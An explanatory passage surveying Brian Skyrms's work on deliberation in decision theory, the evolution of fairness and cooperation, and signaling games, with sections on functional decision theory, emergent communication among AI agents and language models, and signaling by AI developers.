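A probability of 0.5 for each city describes the man's beliefs, but he still has to go to one of them. Armendt compares three accounts that defenders of the causal rule have given of what his resting point is for.

Frank Arntzenius held in 2008 that an ideally rational person is always at the resting point, so the step-by-step process is only a way of finding it. Jim Joyce argued in 2012 that you should use all the free information you can get before you act. In a case like this, you haven't done so until you reach the resting point, where you may pick either city. Armendt thinks the causal rule needs neither addition. At every moment it ranks your acts correctly given what you believe then, and if you run out of time, you should do what looks best at that point.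 In practice, he says, all three views let you take a shortcut if you see that you would end in a tie, and "just pick". Skyrms had suggested something close to Armendt's view when he wrote that someone who can see that no act is ratifiable may as well take the one that looks best now and put up with the regret.

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that following the causal rule leads to bad choices in such cases. In his example, Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot and doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she would hit him if she did. But most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. The causal rule implies that she should shoot, but Egan finds shooting plainly irrational.

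Armendt replies that this was the right advice only for Mary's initial beliefs. As she leans towards shooting, she comes to think that she has the lesion, and the rule then favours holding back, but it favours shooting again as she leans the other way. He suggests that Egan's intuition comes from stopping after one step of this deliberation. I think this answers the charge that the rule simply recommends shooting. But when her deliberation settles, shooting and not shooting are tied, so she may still shoot, and anyone who shares Egan's intuition will find that almost as bad.

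Schwarz raises a different doubt in *Decision problems without equilibria*. Skyrms valued a state of indecision at the average value of the acts it might lead to, which is 0.5 in the example with payoffs of 1 and 0. But suppose Death can also foresee how the man's indecision will turn out. Then staying undecided means certain death and is worth 0, while each city, considered on its own, still offers an even chance of escape. Neither city is then ratifiable, and indecision is not stable either. If Death is always right about people who remain undecided but right only 60% of the time about people who make a firm choice, the man should surely make a firm choice, although the theory does not determine which.

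A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that indecision should not count as an option, and that the resting point is still there without it. Schwarz agreed that it isn't a further option, but said that any theory that leaves people undecided has to consider how indecision harms them. We could avoid the problem by saying that 0.5 only describes what the man should believe. Schwarz objects that decision theory should be "an instruction for building an ideal agent", and an agent needs to act. "Just pick" is good enough advice when nobody punishes hesitation, but Schwarz's cases show that it isn't enough in general.

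### Functional decision theory

Skyrms presented the model to AI researchers himself, in a chapter in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* and in a paper on deliberation and games at a 1990 conference on reasoning about knowledge. The best-known later use in AI theory is by critics of causal decision theory. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the philosopher Ben Levinstein proposed a replacement for causal decision theory, which they called functional decision theory. The *Journal of Philosophy* published a version of the paper in 2020 (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

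On this view, an agent runs a decision procedure that other things may also run. Two calculators with the same program give the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. Similarly, someone who predicts an agent perfectly must in effect be running a copy of that agent. The agent should therefore ask what would happen if its procedure gave each possible answer everywhere it runs. In Newcomb's problem this favours taking one box, since the predictor's copy would also have chosen one box.

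The functional rule differs from the evidential one. Suppose a reliable predictor sends you a letter demanding $1,000. She sends it only if either your house has no termites and you will pay, or it has termites and you won't. Paying is then good evidence that you have no termites, so an evidential agent pays. A functional agent refuses, because the answer its decision procedure gives can't affect whether the house has termites.

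The 2017 paper lists only one work by Skyrms, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. Soares and Levinstein cite it for the model that Arntzenius and Joyce mainly rely on. They accept that, in this model, deliberation leads a causal agent to the resting point, but argue that the agent does badly there.

In Soares and Levinstein's version of Death in Damascus, life is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. The causal agent settles on a 0.4995 probability of fleeing. If the agent then chooses at random with that probability, it always dies, and nearly half the time it also pays the dollar. A functional agent stays in Damascus and keeps the dollar. But this criticism depends on the random choice. Joyce allows the agent to pick either act, so a causal agent could always stay and never pay. Soares and Levinstein answer that agents with accurate beliefs should flee about as often as they expect to.

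They borrow a more damaging case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Both cities are now free, and for $1 you can buy a coin whose fall even Death cannot predict. Letting the coin decide gives you an even chance of living, so buying it seems obviously right. But by the causal rule, at least one of the two cities, Damascus or Aleppo, always looks worth $500 or more, while the coin is worth $499, so the causal agent turns it down and dies.

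Their most general case adds a third destination, Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500, because you get to talk with the gods, and surviving there is worth −$1. In either city, dying is worth nothing and surviving is worth $1,000. Wherever Death is waiting, either city is better than Olympus by at least a dollar, so no standard causal theorist will go to Olympus, with or without Skyrms's dynamics. An agent who follows functional decision theory goes there, meets Death and gets the $500. Causal theorists can reply, as they do to Newcomb's problem, that the choice was already made: Death had picked a place, and the agent would have done better in a city. Readers who accept that reply to Newcomb's problem will probably accept it here.

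Functional decision theory has problems of its own. It requires supposing that a procedure gives a different answer from the one it does give, which is logically impossible, and Soares and Levinstein say that they have no full theory of how to do this. Their treatment of the shooting case is also awkward. In their version, a miss loses 30, a hit gains 10, and shooting is an almost perfect sign of the lesion. A causal agent at the resting point shoots a quarter of the time, nearly always misses, and averages −7.5, when never shooting would give 0. They call this irrational, but the case doesn't specify how the lesion affects a functional agent's choice, and when they fill in the details in one plausible way, their own theory also recommends shooting.

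## The evolution of fairness, cooperation and signals

### From reasoning to evolution

The players in Skyrms's model of deliberation reach an equilibrium, but a game can have many, and the players' starting beliefs determine which one they reach. Suppose Jack and Jill each write down how much they want of a sum of money. If the two demands fit within the sum, each gets what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. People who play this game in the laboratory ask for half. But as Alexander and Skyrms pointed out in *Bargaining with Neighbors* (1999), the theory of rational choice can't explain why. If Jack is sure that Jill will ask for 10%, he should ask for 90%, and if she is sure that he will ask for 90%, she should ask for 10%. These demands are a Nash equilibrium, and so is any other pair that adds up to the whole sum.

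In the early 1990s Skyrms turned from studying what rational players would choose to studying what kinds of behaviour would spread. The players in his new models inherit or copy a strategy without needing to reason, and more successful strategies become more common. Skyrms mainly had cultural evolution in mind, in which people imitate those who do well.

He took his basic equation, the replicator dynamics, from biology:

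rate of change of x = x × (U − average U)

Here x is the share of the population that plays a strategy, U is what that strategy earns on average, and "average U" is what the whole population earns on average. A strategy's share therefore grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. In a version that goes one generation at a time, the new share is the old share × U / average U. For example, a strategy with 20% of the population that earns 6 when the average is 5 will have 24% in the next generation.

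### Dividing the cake

Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, works through a version with a cake and three strategies. Modest players demand 1/3, fair players demand 1/2 and greedy players demand 2/3. Everyone meets partners at random, so the average payoffs are:

- modest: 1/3, because this demand fits with any other
- greedy: 2/3 × the share of modest players
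- fair: 1/2 × the share of players who are not greedy

Demanding half is the only *evolutionarily stable* strategy of the three, meaning that if everyone plays it, a few newcomers playing another will do worse. Among fair players, who get 1/2, a modest newcomer gets 1/3 and a greedy one gets nothing. A greedy newcomer would do much better than modest players, and a modest newcomer would do better than greedy players, who get nothing from each other.

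A mixed population can also be stable. If half the players are modest and half are greedy, both kinds earn an average of 1/3. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 against modest players and nothing against greedy ones, which averages 1/4, so fair players can't spread.

A population's final mix of players depends on its starting mix. If it starts with equal numbers of modest, fair and greedy players, the greedy players earn only 2/9 while the others earn 1/3. Greedy players then fall to 25% of the next generation, which helps the fair players, who eventually take over. But if the population starts with 45% modest, 45% greedy and 10% fair players, the fair players earn less than either of the other groups. They fall to 8.8% of the population, then 7.7%, and keep declining.

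Alexander and Skyrms simulated a finer version with ten dimes, starting from 100,000 random populations. Fair division took over in 62,209 of them. Another 27,469 ended as a mixture of people demanding four dimes and people demanding six, and nearly all the rest ended in more unequal mixtures. The model therefore makes fairness more likely than not, which is a rather weak explanation of something people do almost everywhere in this game.

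Occasional experiments or mistakes could move a population out of such a mixture. The economist Peyton Young showed that if these are rare enough, the population will spend nearly all its time at fair division in the long run. But it may take a very long time to get there. In the four-six mixture, a third of the players demand six. Demanding five pays better than demanding four only when fewer than a fifth of the players demand six. In a population of 10,000, 1,334 of the players who demand six would have to try demanding five at the same time.

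### Correlation and its critics

In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), Skyrms proposed that players might meet their own kind more often than by chance. He raised the probability that a player meets someone with the same strategy from x, the strategy's share of the population, to x + e × (1 − x). With e at 1/5, the balance between modest and greedy players moves to 5/8 modest and 3/8 greedy, where both earn 1/3. But a fair newcomer earns 0.35, because a fifth of its meetings are with other fair players. Fairness therefore spreads from any starting point that includes some fair players. Skyrms called this "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice.

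In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) asked why all players should meet their own kind more often. Fair players benefit from it, but modest players get 1/3 from anyone, and greedy players get nothing from each other. When D'Arms and colleagues let only the fair players seek out their own kind, the modest-greedy trap came back. When they also let greedy players avoid each other, the set of starting points that led into the trap grew by about 67%, and by roughly another 13% when being choosy about partners reduced a player's payoff.

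They also doubted that much of real life resembles this game, which needs a referee to take the cake away, though they allowed that food might spoil while people argue over it. In *Reply to critics*, Skyrms (1999) argued that the game is at least as important for a theory of the social contract as the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

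In his later paper on stability, Skyrms answered D'Arms and colleagues. He showed that small changes to the equations of his correlated model do not change its overall pattern of outcomes, and several of his results also hold for many other rules under which better strategies become more common. He added that he had meant his claim about justice to be modest. His reply only partly answers the objection, since making greedy players avoid each other is not a small change.

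Alexander and Skyrms's work on neighbours is a better answer, because players in their model don't have to seek out their own kind. They put 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player divided ten dimes with each of the eight players around them, then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, taking about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 when players met at random. Fair division failed only when fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players started out fair.

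This is because a fair player just behind the edge of a fair group has eight fair neighbours and earns 40 dimes, while a player across the edge who demands six has three fair neighbours and can earn at most 30 from the other five. So the fair players at the edge have no reason to switch, and players across it start to copy them. A player who demands nine can do better at first, earning up to 45 from five neighbours who each demand one. All the neighbours then copy this player, but players who demand nine get nothing from each other, and fair players soon take back the places they lost.

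To test whether the grid produced fair division, rather than the habit of copying the most successful neighbour, Alexander and Skyrms gave each player a new random set of neighbours in every generation. Fair division then won only 68% of the time. This is strong evidence that fixed neighbours make fair division more likely, at least when players can't choose whom they deal with. The objection still applies if greedy people can move around in search of modest ones.

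### The stag hunt

Choosing partners helps more in the stag hunt, a game Skyrms took from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a hunter's share of a stag is worth 3 and a hare is worth 2. If hunters meet at random, hunting stag pays better only when more than two thirds of the population already do it, so a population of hare hunters will keep hunting hare. In Skyrms and Pemantle's network model, stag hunters get nothing from visiting hare hunters, so they learn to visit each other and then earn 3 every time. Hare hunters may then switch, unless people change strategies so quickly that stag hunting dies out before stag hunters find each other. Hare hunters have no reason to seek out stag hunters because they gain nothing from hunting with them, unlike greedy players, who need modest ones.

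### How signals get their meaning

Skyrms made a much stronger claim about communication, using a game that David Lewis had described in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees which of two equally likely states the world is in and sends signal A or signal B. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses between two acts, one of which is right for each state. Both players get 1 if the act is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a *signaling system*, each signal identifies one state, and the receiver always chooses the right act. The players could use A for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse. The two systems are equally good, so the game gives the players no reason to prefer one.

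In Lewis's account, players keep to a convention because of what they expect of each other. Skyrms showed that these expectations aren't necessary. In one of his 1996 models, a population contains one signaling system and two other strategies, each of which fails when both players use it. Under the replicator dynamics, the signaling system takes over as long as someone uses it at the start. In larger models with several signaling systems, almost every population ends up with one of them. Skyrms concluded that "the emergence of meaning is a moral certainty".

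Two individuals can also learn to signal by trial and error. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2018), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, describe the process with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, each starting with one ball for signal A and one for signal B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, each starting with one ball for each act. Both players draw a ball at random from the relevant urn and put it back. If the act was right, each adds another ball of the kind they drew.

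At first the players succeed half the time. Suppose that in the first round the state is 1, the sender draws A and the receiver chooses act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now has two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A has two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. The next time state 1 comes up, they have a 61% chance of success. In state 2, signal B now succeeds half the time but A only a third of the time, so the sender's urn for state 2 tends to gain more B balls than A balls. One lucky guess has made both players more likely to settle on the same code, although their overall chance of success has risen only to about 51%.

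In 2009, Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved that in this simplest case the players reach a signaling system with probability one. The players do not need to know that they are in a game, or even that there is another player. The theorem describes what happens if they play forever, so it does not guarantee a good code after any particular number of rounds.

Success is no longer guaranteed with more states. With three states and three signals, for example, players may use A for both state 1 and state 2, and use B and C interchangeably for state 3. They then succeed only two thirds of the time. Hu and colleagues proved that the players' expected payoff still tends to rise and eventually settles, but that they have a positive probability of ending up with an imperfect code like this one.

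Unequal probabilities can also leave the players stuck without a code. If state 1 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver who ignores the signals and always chooses act 1 is right 90% of the time. The sender then gains nothing by matching signals to states.

### Information in a signal

In *Signals* (2010), Skyrms measured the information that players create in this way. As Freeborn sets it out in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), the definition is:

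information about a state = log₂ [P(state given the signal) / P(state)]

Before the players have learned anything, a signal leaves the probability of state 1 at 0.5, so the ratio is 1 and the information is 0. Once they have a signaling system, the signal for state 1 raises that probability from 0.5 to 1, so the ratio is 2 and the signal carries 1 bit of information. If the players have only partly learned the system and the signal raises the probability to 0.75, it carries roughly 0.58 bits about state 1.

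A signal also has information about the states it makes less likely. In a signaling system, the signal for state 1 reduces the probability of state 2 to 0, and the formula gives minus infinity for state 2. Skyrms treated this as the special case in which a signal has the kind of content a sentence has, because it rules something out. A signal therefore can't have false content of this kind. If a sender uses the signal in state 2 even one time in a thousand, the probability of state 2 is no longer 0 and the signal doesn't rule it out. This is awkward for a theory of meaning, since people and animals make mistakes and sometimes deceive each other.

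Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, object to Skyrms's emphasis on information. By their count, Lewis's book uses "coordination" 138 times and "information" 11 times, while *Signals* uses "coordination" 7 times and "information" 358 times. Lewis was mainly interested in how signals help people act together. Zubek and colleagues think Skyrms's change of emphasis made it easier for later researchers to treat meaning as a list that matches signals to things. They argue that this leaves out much of language, including grammar, useful ambiguity and the back-and-forth of conversation. This is a fair criticism of what the models cover, but it doesn't affect the theorems.

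### Codes that AI agents invent

*Signals* is now a standard reference in research on emergent communication, which studies how artificial agents, often neural networks, develop codes that nobody taught them. Researchers usually borrow the signaling game and sometimes the urn model of learning, but they are interested in languages more complex than one signal per state.

In *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*, Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020) studied whether agents could learn to use a word for "not". Their game extends an earlier one that Steinert-Threlkeld had built on Skyrms's work. In one version, there are eight states in four pairs of opposites, but only five symbols. Agents who don't use one of the symbols to mean "not" can succeed at most half the time. Groups of five agents with urn-style learning averaged 93.5% success at best,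 and neural networks also learned to use negation. The agents could already turn a state into its opposite, so they didn't have to invent negation, only agree on a symbol for it.

Freeborn borrowed the urn learning and the definition of information to study how agents understand the parts of a message. Suppose one signal means "dress" or "suit" and another means "red" or "blue". A person who catches only "red" can still use it, but a standard urn learner cannot, because it has learned only how to respond to complete pairs of signals. Freeborn designed one receiver that learns from each signal separately and another that learns from the parts as well as the whole. Both could use one part of a message when the other was missing. Skyrms had worked on this problem with Barrett and Calvin Cochran, using extra agents that direct how the others learn. Freeborn's solution is simpler, and his first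 receiver is equivalent to a small neural network.

*The rise and evolution of a referential code* (Chrupała, 2026) simulates colonies of bee-like agents. Some honeybees dance on a horizontal comb and point straight at food. Others dance on a vertical comb, where they can't point at the food, and use the angle from vertical to show its direction relative to the sun. In the simulations, pointing evolved when food was moderately hard to find, but not when it was so scarce that agents rarely had any to report, or so plentiful that they could find it without help.

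Chrupała then gave vertical combs an extra benefit. If the benefit was large enough and mutations were of a suitable size, colonies switched from one code to the other without communication breaking down. Real bees may not have followed this path, since a recent reconstruction suggests that their common ancestor already danced vertically. Chrupała cites Skyrms for the idea that codes can evolve without prior agreement if senders and receivers stay coordinated, but does not use his equations.

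Language models can also play Lewis's game. *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) cites *Signals* as an analysis of the game, but its agents learn differently from Skyrms's. The models stay fixed, and each agent chooses what to do based on a record of the last 20 rounds. In each of 200 rounds, the sender had to tell the receiver which of four objects to pick, using short strings of letters with no preset meaning. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

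Some agents could also keep a private notebook of up to 150 words. With 25 possible messages for the eight objects in the game, agents with notebooks succeeded about 87% of the time. Spare messages generally helped them, while agents without notebooks did worse when there were too many messages to keep track of. But the results varied a lot, and in another test with 27 possible messages, agents with notebooks finished at 65%, no better than agents without them. The researchers had also told the agents to develop a consistent code and reuse it, so the agents started with much more than the urn learners did. Talebirad and colleagues add that larger groups of language models have developed shared names for things without being given the names.

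### Signals from AI developers

Skyrms's ideas have also reached AI governance. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, treats the public behaviour of AI companies as signals about whether their work will benefit society. These signals include published ethics principles, fairness scores and agreement to independent audits. Rosenstock's basic model of a sender and a receiver draws heavily on *Signals*, as does the idea that a signal gets its meaning from how a community uses it. The paper presents a framework and doesn't include an experiment.

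On this view, a company's promise to behave well carries information only if companies that make such promises behave better than those that don't. A regulator should therefore ask how easily a company could send the signal without behaving as promised. An audit that a careless company would fail is more informative than a statement that any company could publish. But a signal that is too burdensome to send may put careful companies at a disadvantage, and companies may learn to satisfy a measure without behaving in the way it was meant to show.

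The 2009 theorem offers little reassurance here because it assumes that both players gain whenever the receiver gets things right, and a company with something to hide may gain when the public gets things wrong. Rosenstock starts with a sender who wants the receiver to know the truth, then considers costs, noise and differences in what the two sides want. Signals could still help companies that want to be careful but fear that their competitors won't be. Rosenstock cites Skyrms's 2011 paper with Santos and Pacheco, on signals exchanged before a game, for this point.
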